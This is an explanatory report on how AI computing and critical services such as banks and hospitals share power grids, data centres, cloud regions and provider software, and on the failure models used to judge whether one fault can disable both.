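# Shared infrastructure between AI training and critical services, and the risk that both fail together

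## What AI computing and critical services share, and how shared things fail

Artificial intelligence, card payments, hospital records and tax systems all run in data centres, which are buildings full of servers that turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Some organisations own the buildings they use. Many others rent computing from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell it to both AI developers and banks.

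Engineers and financial regulators worry about this overlap because one broken part can stop otherwise unrelated services. How justified this worry is depends on which parts AI and critical services share, and on what happens in the first minutes after one of those parts fails.

### From the transmission line to the rack

The largest cloud data centres draw 100 megawatts or more. At that size, they need their own substations and a direct connection to the transmission network, according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*. *Modeling Framework for Data Center* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a utility substation usually supplies the site at 13.8 to 34.5 kilovolts, transformers reduce this to about 400 volts, and transfer switches can switch between supplies.

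Sites that must avoid downtime duplicate the whole power path. One Google Cloud facility in Britain has two independent utility feeders, a complete second power path for every critical load, and a further standby connection that staff switch over by hand (Google Cloud, 2026). An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which is a bank of batteries, and diesel generators back up the feeders. The batteries last about five minutes. In that time a controller has to detect the loss of voltage, start the generators, synchronize them and transfer the load. If it fails, and nobody finds another supply in time, the servers lose power even if the fuel tanks are full.

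Servers also tolerate very little variation in voltage. Under the industry's standard tolerance curve, which Talukdar and colleagues reproduce, anything below 70% of normal voltage counts as a dropout, and equipment need only withstand 120% for three milliseconds. A UPS therefore has to respond to disturbances much smaller than a blackout. A data centre can switch to its own batteries during a disturbance that neighbours notice as a flicker, and the grid then suddenly loses a large load.

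The last stage is the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. An ordinary rack uses 7 to 10 kilowatts and an AI rack uses 30 to 100, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). The newest equipment uses more. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's Vera Rubin system at 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack.

All of this power ends up as heat, and servers that cannot shed it have to shut down. Cooling takes 20 to 40% of a data centre's energy, according to PNNL's *Everything You Need to Know About Building Data Centers, in One Place* (2026). In most designs, the chillers, pumps and air handlers have their own electrical distribution, separate from that of the servers, so cooling can fail while the servers still have power.

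Cooling also comes back more slowly than electricity. ACHR News' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off* (CRACs are computer room air conditioners) describes a deliberately conservative engineering model of a utility failure. In the model, the first generator takes over at 10 seconds, the chillers regain power at 45 seconds, and full cooling capacity returns only after eight and a half minutes. Meanwhile the servers run on batteries and keep heating the room, and a rack that draws ten times the power gives off ten times the heat.

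### Regions, zones and the control plane

Cloud providers sell computing by region and availability zone. A region is a group of data centres in one metropolitan area, and a zone is a separately powered part of a region. Zones are meant to contain faults. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, places a region's zones up to about 100 kilometres apart, gives each its own generators and cooling, designs them to draw on separate substations, and staggers software updates so that a bad one does not reach every zone at once.

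Zones have to be far enough apart that a fire or flood affects only one, yet close enough that data crosses between them in a few milliseconds. This short delay lets a bank's database write each payment in two zones before confirming it, so if one zone loses power, the other already holds every completed transaction. Doing the same across a continent would slow every payment down. The ECB (2025), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, lists the use of several active data centres with independent power and network connections among its good practices for critical functions, and cautions that two synchronised data centres in one physical location might not be enough.

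Separate cloud zones can share a data centre. According to Google Cloud's *Geography and regions*, a region normally has three or more zones in at least three data centres, but in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal the three zones occupy only one or two. Google is expanding those regions to three data centres each.

Cloud software is also divided into a control plane, which creates, moves and configures resources, and a data plane, which does the customers' work. To start one rented server, the AWS control plane has to find a machine with room on it, allocate network connections, set up storage and issue credentials. A server that is already running needs none of this. Control planes have more moving parts and, as AWS acknowledges, fail more often. *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, the bank Capital One's account of how it designs for the cloud, therefore advises that a traffic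 router should keep running on its existing settings if the screen for reconfiguring it breaks.

A careful customer therefore arranges not to need the control plane in an emergency. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a service that needs six servers but runs nine, three in each of three zones. If one zone fails, the service still has six servers running and doesn't need to start any more. This costs 50% more than running six and requesting replacements after a failure. The cheaper approach works only if the control plane is healthy and the surviving zones have spare machines when many other customers are also requesting them.

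### Training, inference and ordinary cloud work

Frontier training means building the most capable AI models by running tens of thousands of chips or more in sync for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Frontier training, inference, and ordinary cloud work differ in where they can run and how much harm an interruption does.

A training run is a single job spread across many chips. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that each chip processes its slice of the data and shares the result with all the others, and then they all update the model together, so one slow part leaves the rest idle. A power cut anywhere in the cluster can stop the whole run. But little is lost, because the job regularly saves its state (a checkpoint) and can resume from the last copy, and no customer is waiting for an answer. The site also doesn't have to be near customers.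 Microsoft built its Atlanta training site far from its first one in Wisconsin because it could get land and power there, and joined the two with a dedicated network.

This tolerance shows in the electrical design. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company chose a site in Atlanta with a very reliable utility supply, then left out the on-site generators, UPS and dual power cords for its AI chips. It aims for 99.99% availability, which allows under an hour of downtime a year, at the price usually paid for 99.9%, which allows almost nine. Such a site relies on the public grid alone, and Microsoft accepts that because a stopped training run is a nuisance, while a stopped payment system would do much more harm.

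Inference is harder to classify. Mughees and colleagues point out that an operator generally cannot defer or interrupt live requests without breaking the service, although bulk jobs, such as summarising a million documents overnight, can wait. Operators can move inference to another site only if that site has suitable AI chips free. If a hospital or bank builds a model into its procedures, its own operations then depend partly on the model staying available.

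Ordinary cloud work ranges from hobby websites to clearing systems, and the customer decides how much interruption to accept. Google Cloud recommends a single zone for work that can tolerate downtime, several zones for work that must keep running if one fails, and several regions for business-critical work.

The sizes in the table come from Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*.

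| | Number of sites | Power per site | Where it can run | Effect of an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | A few dozen | Hundreds of megawatts to 10 gigawatts | Wherever there is land and power | The job stops, then resumes from a checkpoint |
| Inference | Hundreds | Hundreds of megawatts | Wherever there are AI chips, preferably near users | Live requests fail at once; bulk jobs wait |
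| Ordinary cloud work | Hundreds | Up to 100 megawatts | Almost any zone | Depends on how much redundancy the customer bought |

Operators often build a site for either training or inference, but its use can change. Microsoft designed its Atlanta site to switch between kinds of AI work, and a site that trains a model in March may be serving users in June.

### Four places to meet

AI and critical services can meet at four layers, and sharing at one of them implies nothing about the others.

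The most widely shared infrastructure is the power grid. Microsoft's Atlanta site draws power from the same public grid as the homes, hospitals and bank branches around it. A fault on that grid can reach all of them even if they share no computers, though the hospitals will probably have generators.

AI computing and critical services can also share a building. Many firms rent space in colocation data centres, whose owners lease room and equipment to several commercial customers, as *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes. Cloud providers also rent space. Google, for example, leases some of its data centres from third parties. A bank that uses two cloud providers for safety could therefore have both copies of its system in one leased building, alongside an AI company's servers. For this reason, the ECB accepts a second provider as a safeguard only where the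 physical locations do not overlap.

The clearest example of sharing within a cloud region is Google's "AI zones", which hold large numbers of AI chips for training and inference and lie some distance from the region's standard zones. Each AI zone has a parent, which is a standard zone in the same region. The parent of the Austin AI zone is in the Dallas region, and the parent of the one in Lincoln, Nebraska, is in Council Bluffs, Iowa. According to Google Cloud's *AI Zones*, an AI zone and its parent share software update schedules and sometimes infrastructure, so trouble in the parent could also affect the AI zone. Google advises customers against relying on the two to back each other up. One bad update could therefore affect both a training job in Austin and an insurer's database in Dallas.

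The last layer is the provider as a whole. Every Google Cloud service, in every region, depends on common systems that check identity and permissions. Google has built these to survive the loss of a region, so a power cut should not bring them down, but a faulty change to the identity system can spread everywhere the system runs. AWS separates its commercial, Chinese and US government regions by running an independent identity system for each group. A commercial bank and a commercial AI developer are normally in the same group, so they depend on the same identity system.

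A training campus with its own buildings will mainly share the grid and the provider's software with critical services. Inference can share all four layers with them, since it benefits from being near the same users.

### How a fault spreads

In a common-cause failure, several systems stop because they all depended on one thing, such as a power feed or a configuration file. In a cascading failure, one system's collapse causes the next, for instance when load shifts onto a neighbour and overwhelms it. The two look alike from outside because in both, many services go down within the same hour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, notes that correlation does not by itself demonstrate a cascade. To show one, an investigator has to trace how one failure caused the next.

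Competition for scarce spare capacity is a less familiar way for services to fail together. When a zone fails, its customers all turn to the remaining zones at once. Those zones are healthy but lack room, so customers who did not buy spare servers in advance join a queue. According to Google Cloud's report on the British facility, sudden demand surges on neighbouring zones were one of two main reasons a local power loss had effects elsewhere in the region. The other was control-plane links that crossed zone boundaries. Competition can turn into a cascade if the queue brings down the remaining zones, but it does damage even if they stay up.

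AI and critical services compete only for resources that both can use. A payments database has little use for AI chips, and a bank cannot simply move into one of Google's AI zones to escape a failure elsewhere, because Google restricts the creation of ordinary servers there. The two can compete for power, space, network capacity, control-plane capacity, and ordinary processors. AI sites also use many of these processors, and Microsoft says its AI network has millions of processor cores.

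The remedies also differ. Separating the shared part prevents a common-cause failure but doesn't relieve a shortage of spare machines. Buying spare machines doesn't help if they can only be reached through the same broken login system.

### Three claims

People who warn about AI and critical infrastructure tend to conflate three claims. Suppose a storm destroys a substation, and a training campus and a payment processor both lose power.

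In this case, the same failure does hit both AI and critical services. Showing this requires only a map of what they share. AI is affected by the failure but doesn't cause it, so the payment processor would have been disrupted in the same way if the campus had been a steelworks.

Showing that AI makes such failures more likely requires evidence of a failure that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the AI load. There are plausible mechanisms. For example, Bashir and colleagues describe training sites whose demand swings by hundreds of megawatts within seconds because the chips work in step, whereas the demand of millions of ordinary users averages out. But a plausible mechanism does not show that AI load has caused or worsened an outage, and the storm is not evidence that it has.

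The claim that AI makes recovery harder can be true even when AI played no part in causing the outage. The campus might take up grid capacity that the utility needs to reroute power. AI customers might already hold the servers that the payment processor wants to rent, or the engineers making the repair might depend on an AI model that went down in the same storm. Testing this claim requires comparing recovery times or refused requests for capacity, but outage reports focus on causes and do not always include either.

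## Models of how one fault disables many services

Reliability engineers, cloud architects, physicists and grid planners all have models of how one fault can disable many services at once. The mathematics is mostly simple, but it is harder to decide which assumptions fit a real data centre or grid, because small changes in the assumptions change the predicted outcome from a minor shortage to a collapse.

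### Two power paths and a shared cause

Suppose a data centre has two power paths, and each fails with probability 0.01 in a given year. If the failures are independent, meaning that losing one path does not make losing the other more likely, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years on average.

Real power paths usually have something in common, such as a substation, a maintenance contractor or the software in their controllers. The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming developed in the 1970s, covers all of these with one number, beta (β), which is the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from shared causes. Shared failures take out both paths together, and the rest stay independent:

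P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two services each have a 0.01 probability of failing, and a tenth of failures are shared, the probability that both fail from a shared cause is 0.001 and the probability that both fail independently is 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

In the beta-factor model, adding a third path only cuts the risk from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the shared cause disables all three. If the paths failed independently, the risk would fall to one in a million. To do better, engineers have to make the paths less alike, for example by using different manufacturers or cable routes. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear plant controls, describes diversity as reducing these failures but never eliminating them.

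The calculation also understates the added risk from sharing, because it counts any two failures in the same year as a double failure, even if they don't overlap. If each failure lasts a day, two independent failures in the same year overlap only about once in 180 cases, whereas a shared cause disables both paths at the same time. The chance of losing all power is then about 1,800 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

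The result depends on β, which engineers often have to estimate by judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), also about nuclear plants, gives a method that scores eight features of a design and adds up the points. The worst possible design gets a β of 0.3 and the best gets 0.001. If two paths each fail once a century, a β of 0.3 makes a double failure 30 times as likely as it would be if the paths were independent, and a β of 0.001 makes it 1.1 times as likely. The example's β of 0.1 is within this range, but it is illustrative and was not measured at any data centre. Measurements of β are scarce. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together.

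The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables every copy, which is reasonable for two cables but crude for a cloud region with dozens of buildings. The alpha-factor model instead estimates what share of failures involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk analysts for commercial nuclear plants mostly use this model or a closely related one. Other models represent shocks that strike the whole system, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) names two that safety analysts use. In the binomial failure rate model, each component has the same chance of failing in a shock, which suits a storm that floods some buildings and spares others. In the lethal-shock model, a shock can disable everything at once, as a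 faulty update to a provider's identity system might.

Designers of AI data centres still use the independence assumption. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models sites that generate their own electricity from gas. Each plant can meet full demand with its largest turbine out of action, and the expected shortfall is calculated with a binomial formula that assumes turbines fail independently. Yet each plant uses a single turbine model to keep operations simple, and common-cause failures mainly affect groups of identical or similar machines. The design does include a different kind of safeguard, diesel generators that can carry the entire site and have at least 72 hours of fuel.

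If AI and a bank depend on the same substation, β is above zero. This supports the first of the three claims, that one failure disables both. The second claim, that AI makes failures more likely, requires evidence that the AI load raised p or β, for example by overheating a transformer.

### Spare capacity

Duplication works only if the surviving copies have room for the failed copy's work. If one of a cloud region's three equal availability zones fails, the other two have to carry all the work, so the load on each rises by a factor of 1.5. They can do this only if each was at most two-thirds full. If all three were 75% full, the remaining two would have 2.25 zones' worth of work, and 0.25 of the 2.25, or about 11%, would go unserved.

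For N equal zones at utilisation u, losing one is safe if

u ≤ (N − 1)/N

and above that limit the share of work that goes unserved is

1 − (N − 1)/(N × u)

| Number of zones | Highest safe utilisation | Unserved if zones were 75% full | Unserved if zones were 90% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 67% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 17% |
| 6 | 83% | 0% | 7% |

A service spread over more zones needs fewer servers to survive the loss of one zone, provided the zones fail separately. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* describes a service that needs ten servers at its peak. To survive the loss of a zone, it has to run 20 servers if it uses two zones, but only 15 if it uses three. If two of the three zones share a building, a fire there leaves one zone to carry the whole load, so the share of its servers' capacity that the service can safely use drops from 67% to 33%.

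The formula applies both to one customer's servers and to a whole region, and can give different results for each. A customer who keeps a third of its servers idle is safe whatever other customers do, but customers who plan to request servers after a failure all rely on the same pool of spare machines.

AI can use up that pool. If ordinary customers fill 60% of each of three zones, losing one zone pushes the other two to 90%, and everything still runs. If AI work that also uses ordinary processors, such as preparing training data, takes another 15% of each zone, the region is at 75%, and losing a zone leaves 11% of the work with nowhere to go. The provider's rules determine which work that is. If the provider stops AI jobs first, they absorb the entire shortage and banks are unaffected. If it serves requests in order of arrival, a payment company may have to queue behind a training job that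 could have waited. This mechanism supports the third claim, that AI makes recovery harder, but it disappears if providers keep enough machines in reserve or can evict low-priority work.

The 11% figure also assumes that overloaded zones serve what they can and turn away the rest. In the physicists' overload model, any node (a machine, substation or zone) pushed beyond its capacity fails completely and passes its load on. Each node's capacity is its normal load multiplied by 1 + α, where α is its tolerance. A zone that is 75% full has a tolerance of one-third. Losing one of three such zones raises the load on each of the other two by half, so both fail, and the region loses all its work instead of 11%. Whether a system sheds excess load in a controlled way can therefore matter more than how much spare capacity it has.

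*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a 2020 review by Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, reports that in the overload model, networks with a few highly connected hubs usually survive the failure of a random node, but losing the busiest node starts a cascade. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds that a few connections to neighbouring networks let a network send excess load elsewhere, while too many also let excess load in. An individual network's largest cascades are rarest at an intermediate level of connection, although the networks taken together suffer larger ones.

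### Networks that depend on each other

In the overload model, failure spreads because load shifts to other components. In another model, it spreads through dependence. For example, the power grid needs communications for control, and the communications need power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) reduced this to a problem they could solve exactly.

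They imagined a power network and a communication network with the same number of nodes. Links join nodes at random inside each network, and each power node depends on one communication node, which depends on it in return. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some power nodes fail at random, and their partners in the communication network fail with them.
2. The failures break each network into fragments. Only nodes in the largest connected piece, the giant component, keep working.
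3. Every node cut off in one network disables its partner in the other, which breaks that network into smaller fragments.
4. The damage goes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

If a fraction p of nodes survives the initial failure and each node has k links on average, the fraction P still working at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network the equation is the same without the square. The square appears because a node now has to belong to the giant component of both networks. With an average of four links per node, the two equations give these results:

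| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The interdependent pair looks only somewhat weaker until the initial damage reaches about 38.6%, when 31% of the nodes still work. Slightly more damage leaves none. A single network declines smoothly and falls apart only when 75% of its nodes are gone. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, give much less protection when networks are coupled, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

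Later work found that whether the collapse is sudden depends on how many nodes need a partner and how far away that partner can be. Valdez and colleagues report that in randomly linked networks the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can run without a partner, perhaps because they have batteries. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) places the nodes on a map and limits the distance between partners. When that distance is short, damage grows locally. Once partners can be more than about eight grid steps apart, the whole system can collapse abruptly. A hospital that depends on the nearest substation resembles the first case. Hospitals across a continent that depend on one distant cloud region look more like the second, though the model's grid steps don't translate directly into miles.

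### The power engineers' objection

Electricity divides among all the available lines according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, so when one line fails, the next to overload can be hundreds of miles away. A substation can also have no power even though it is still connected to the rest of the grid.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well loss of connectivity predicts the size of a blackout. They removed up to ten substations at a time from 40 areas of the eastern US grid, either at random or by targeting important ones, and calculated the blackout from the physics of power flow. They compared its size with the loss of connectivity, measured by how many generators each point could no longer reach. The correlation was 0.477, so connectivity accounted for less than a quarter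 of the variation in blackout size. For random failures the correlation was only 0.21. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by under 10% caused very large blackouts, so a simple map of connections can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

Hines and colleagues criticised models of a single grid. Four years later, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) examined models of a grid coupled to a communication network in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, linked a varying share of the nodes to a communication network, and disabled 5% of them at random. In the Buldyrev model, each additional link between the networks made the failures worse. The links instead reduced the failures when the researchers added power flows and a control centre that used the communication network to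 detect overloads and reduce demand, even if communication nodes could lose power. The links became harmful again only in a version where losing a communication node instantly shut down the generators and customers at the same place, a dependence that engineers design their systems to avoid.

The disagreement is therefore about what a component does when it loses something it depends on. If it stops at once, the networks can bring each other down. If it carries on with its last settings, as AWS wants its customers' servers to do when the control plane fails, the links between the networks mostly help. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) fall between the two camps in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*. They found that dependence between the networks can cause cascades, that a model must include power flow to describe them properly, and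 that good control can limit the damage.

Two of the original model's creators, Sergey Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin, have since conceded much of this in a review with Valdez and colleagues, where they write that the model "cannot be directly applied" to the grid and its control system. One reason is that operators sometimes deliberately split a grid into islands to stop a cascade, and the model would count every island except the largest as failed. They defend simple models as a way to find possible mechanisms, and leave predictions about particular systems to engineers.

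### When the damage slows the repair

Danziger and Barabási (2020) argue in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* that convincing evidence of failures spreading from one real-world network to another is scarce, and that networks more often delay each other's repair. For example, a flooded road can keep a crew from reaching a power line that failed for another reason.

Researchers collected more than five million US power outages from utilities' online maps during 2019. During Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded the Houston area that September, over 95% of outages more than 30 kilometres from flooded roads ended within ten hours, but 40% of those within five kilometres of a flooded road lasted longer. A shortage of crews would have slowed repairs everywhere, so the flooded roads are the better explanation for the delays.

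Their model makes the repair rate depend on the supporting network:

repair rate = normal rate × (1 − α(1 − y))

Here y is the fraction of the nearby supporting network that still works, and α is how strongly repairs depend on that network (a different α from the overload model's tolerance). If repairs depend on the network completely and only 40% of it works, a ten-hour repair takes 25 hours. When each network needs the other for repairs, the model also has a state in which both are down and neither can restart the other. A large enough shock can push both into that state even if their normal repair rates are high.

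Valdez and colleagues cite Italy's 2003 blackout as a case where failing communications accelerated the failure of the grid. But Danziger and Barabási say that the loss of communications caused no further grid failures and instead prolonged the recovery by making it hard for operators to coordinate. A 2025 review, *Multilayer network science*, supports Danziger and Barabási's general point, describing instant failures across networks as rare in practice.

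This version of interdependence fits AI and critical services better than the 2010 model. A bank's systems do not stop because a training run has stopped, but during a power shortage, electricity that goes to a data centre is unavailable to other users, and the people restoring the grid may need computing. *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) models this trade-off. Adjusting the data centre's power quota as conditions changed improved the paper's measure of resilience by more than 20%. Because this is a simulated case study, it supports the mechanism but does not show how often it matters.

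### Planning for the largest single loss

Grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the system to keep working after the loss of any one component. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) applies this rule to reserves in its *BAL-002-2 Reliability Standard*, which requires operators to hold reserve at least equal to their "Most Severe Single Contingency". According to *Definition and Formulation of Inertia Service Incorporating Inverter-Based Resources* (2026), many systems set this at the capacity of their largest unit. In such a system, an operator whose largest generator produces 1,400 megawatts keeps at least 1,400 megawatts ready, however many smaller generators it has.

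The rule assumes that large generators fail independently. They rarely fail within minutes of each other, so covering the loss of the largest one is normally enough. NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2015), the background document to the standard, explains that the standard deliberately excludes larger losses. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved the standard in 2017 but told NERC to study the risks from losses above the limit.

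Those rules concern lost supply. When demand is lost instead, generators suddenly produce more than customers use, and the grid's frequency rises. For a long time, planners could assume that customers were too small and varied to cause this together. Bashir and colleagues call this the load-diversity assumption and say it has governed grid operation for a century.

Suppose 60 data centres draw 25 megawatts each, and each has a 1% chance of switching to its own batteries during a given grid fault. The grid then loses an average of 15 megawatts of demand per fault. If the sites behave independently, the chance that six or more switch together, removing at least 150 megawatts, is about 3 in 100,000. If they all have the same equipment with the same settings, the average loss is still 15 megawatts, but one fault in a hundred removes all 1,500 megawatts, the size of a large power station. A rule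 based on the largest single customer misses this risk because no customer is bigger than 25 megawatts.

*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) describes a load transfer event in Virginia, in which many data centres moved to backup power at nearly the same moment. It involved about 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 megawatts. This also happens outside computing. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes a series of line faults near Odessa, Texas, that cut demand by about 1,600 megawatts in December 2022. Oil and gas sites accounted for about 420 megawatts of that drop, and ten large electronic loads accounted for 162.

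The initial fault can be ordinary. Gravois (2026), an engineer at the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reports many events in the past three years in which large electronic loads dropped out even though the grid's protection worked as designed. Under an N−1 plan, the grid should easily survive such a fault, but the plan accounts only for the failed line and not for customers whose equipment drops out when the voltage dips.

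One remedy is to count every customer response to a fault as part of the same loss. ERCOT (2025) simulated a severe fault at every 345-kilovolt substation in a region of west and north-west Texas expected to hold 11.3 of the state's 15.2 gigawatts of large electronic loads. It then ranked the locations by how much demand each fault would remove and compared those losses with a threshold of 2,600 megawatts. The result depends on whether the lost demand returns, and how quickly. An earlier ERCOT study assumed that it stayed off, according to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), although some data centres return after a few seconds. A quick return helps the frequency recover, but Henry (2026) warns in *Large Load Risk* that too rapid a return also has to be managed.

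### What records could confirm or refute

The beta-factor model predicts the ratio of single to double failures. At the failure rates above, 1,000 data centres with two power paths each would have about one double failure in ten years if the paths failed independently, and about eleven if β were 0.1. Measuring this ratio requires maintenance logs as well as outage reports, because a site that loses one path and stays up has no outage to report. Another test is to compare sites with two paths to sites with three, which should lose all power almost equally often if shared causes dominate.

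If spare capacity is the only limit when one of a region's N zones fails, customers in the surviving zones who already have enough servers should notice nothing. Those requesting new servers should be refused if the region was more than (N − 1)/N full. If customers who requested no new servers also see their services slow down, overload or a shared control plane is involved and the formula is wrong. Attributing the refusals to AI would also require comparing regions where AI work occupies many ordinary processors with regions where it doesn't, to see whether refusals differ.

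The Buldyrev model requires power equipment to fail, communications to fail as a result, and then more power equipment to fail because communications did. A log that stops at the communications failure shows ordinary dependence on electricity and no feedback. Near the threshold, the model also predicts a long plateau in which little seems to happen before everything collapses. Recovery coupling predicts slower repairs where supporting services are down, but no extra failures. Danziger and Barabási's comparison of nearby and distant outages could test this for cloud services too, if providers published when each customer's service came back.

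Researchers can check overload models against the sizes of real blackouts. Valdez and colleagues report that grid models which remove one overloaded line at a time produce blackouts of all sizes, roughly following a power law, as in the historical record. Models that remove all overloaded parts at once tend to produce either small blackouts or enormous ones.

Grid planners can test whether large customers act independently or alike by tracking how the largest simultaneous drop in demand changes as data centres multiply. If customers act independently, that drop should stay close to the size of the largest customer. If they act alike, it should grow with the total demand exposed to the same voltage dip, as Gravois expects. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) cautions that cryptocurrency mines dominate the Texas events and may have different protection settings from data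 centres, so the records need to be sorted by type of customer.

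## How much AI and critical services actually share

To apply any of these models, an analyst has to know where each service runs, which grid feeds it and who holds the spare machines. Satellite photographs and building permits show where the largest AI campuses are, and utilities publish some demand figures, but banks and hospitals rarely disclose which buildings or cloud regions they use.

### The largest AI campuses

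Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, keeps public records of large AI sites. It finds them through company announcements, news reports and permits, then estimates their size, often by counting the cooling units visible from above. In late 2026 it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

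These were the five largest by IT power, with their computing capacity expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Campus | Location | Owner | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
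| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Atlanta campus could therefore be larger than the one in Abilene. The ranking also changes quickly. On 6 November, New Carlisle ranked first and Colossus 2 was listed at about 946 megawatts, 300 less than in the table. Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts.

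The company that uses a campus often doesn't own it. OpenAI uses Abilene, which Oracle owns, and Anthropic uses New Carlisle, which Amazon owns. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, an older Memphis site that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. A failure at one of these campuses could therefore disrupt an AI company that owns none of the equipment there.

All five campuses are primarily for AI, although public records don't fully describe how each connects to its owner's other systems. Microsoft designed the Atlanta site for AI work. Meta and SpaceXAI are not among the three largest cloud providers. Amazon and Oracle sell general cloud services, but Epoch AI's names for New Carlisle and Abilene each include a single AI customer.

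### Why separate campuses leave most of AI unaccounted for

These campuses are a good reason to doubt that AI and critical services share much infrastructure. A fire at Abilene would stop OpenAI's work there without affecting a bank's servers. Some campuses won't start out on the public grid. Microsoft's planned campus of about two gigawatts in Pecos, Texas, will at first depend on an on-site gas plant, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*.

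But frontier training at a few giant campuses is only part of AI. The five campuses in the table have 28% of the IT power in Epoch AI's records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that those records cover 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). Multiplying the two shares suggests that the five campuses hold roughly an eighth of the world total. This estimate is crude because some chips do more computing per watt than others, but it implies that most AI computing capacity is elsewhere.

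Some AI computing takes place in buildings that look like any other cloud data centre. Epoch AI notes that a standard AWS building, which has no obvious cooling fans outside, can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. It adds that sites under 100 megawatts are hard to find and could add up to a large total. Its records mostly leave out data centres that opened before 2024, so they can miss older buildings whose owners have since installed AI chips.

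Customers want AI inference near their other applications and data because distance adds delay, according to Amazon's account of chief executive Andy Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders. Amazon profits if customers believe this, but the delay is real. For example, an AI system that checks each card payment for fraud works better a few kilometres from the payment database than across a continent. Smaller training runs don't need to be nearby, but a customer can start one on any AI chips that its cloud region offers.

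General cloud regions do offer graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI work uses. Owen Sayers, a consultant on public sector computing, counts ten types of GPU in Microsoft's UK South region. Computer Weekly's *Azure customers up in arms over 'full' UK South region* quotes him in its report on shortages there. Google's AI zones, which share update schedules with their parent zones, are also inside regions that banks can rent.

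A site's purpose can change too. GlobeSt (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data centre and switched to frontier AI in early 2025. It was expected to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Even if cooling adds 50% to the 676 megawatts in the table, Prometheus is well short of 1,360, but it is already one of the largest AI sites in the world.

So the objection holds for the buildings used for the largest training runs but fails for much of the rest of AI. Nobody outside the companies can say how much. Epoch AI finds that AI developers and the cloud providers they rent from often keep their arrangements secret, including what share of a site the developer uses.

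### The grid under northern Virginia

Separate buildings often depend on the same grid. Epoch AI expects nearly every site that starts with its own power plant to connect to the grid eventually, as Microsoft plans to do at Pecos. The sites are also clustered, with 15 of the 99 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Epoch AI's researchers found AWS and Microsoft data centres near Prometheus in Ohio.

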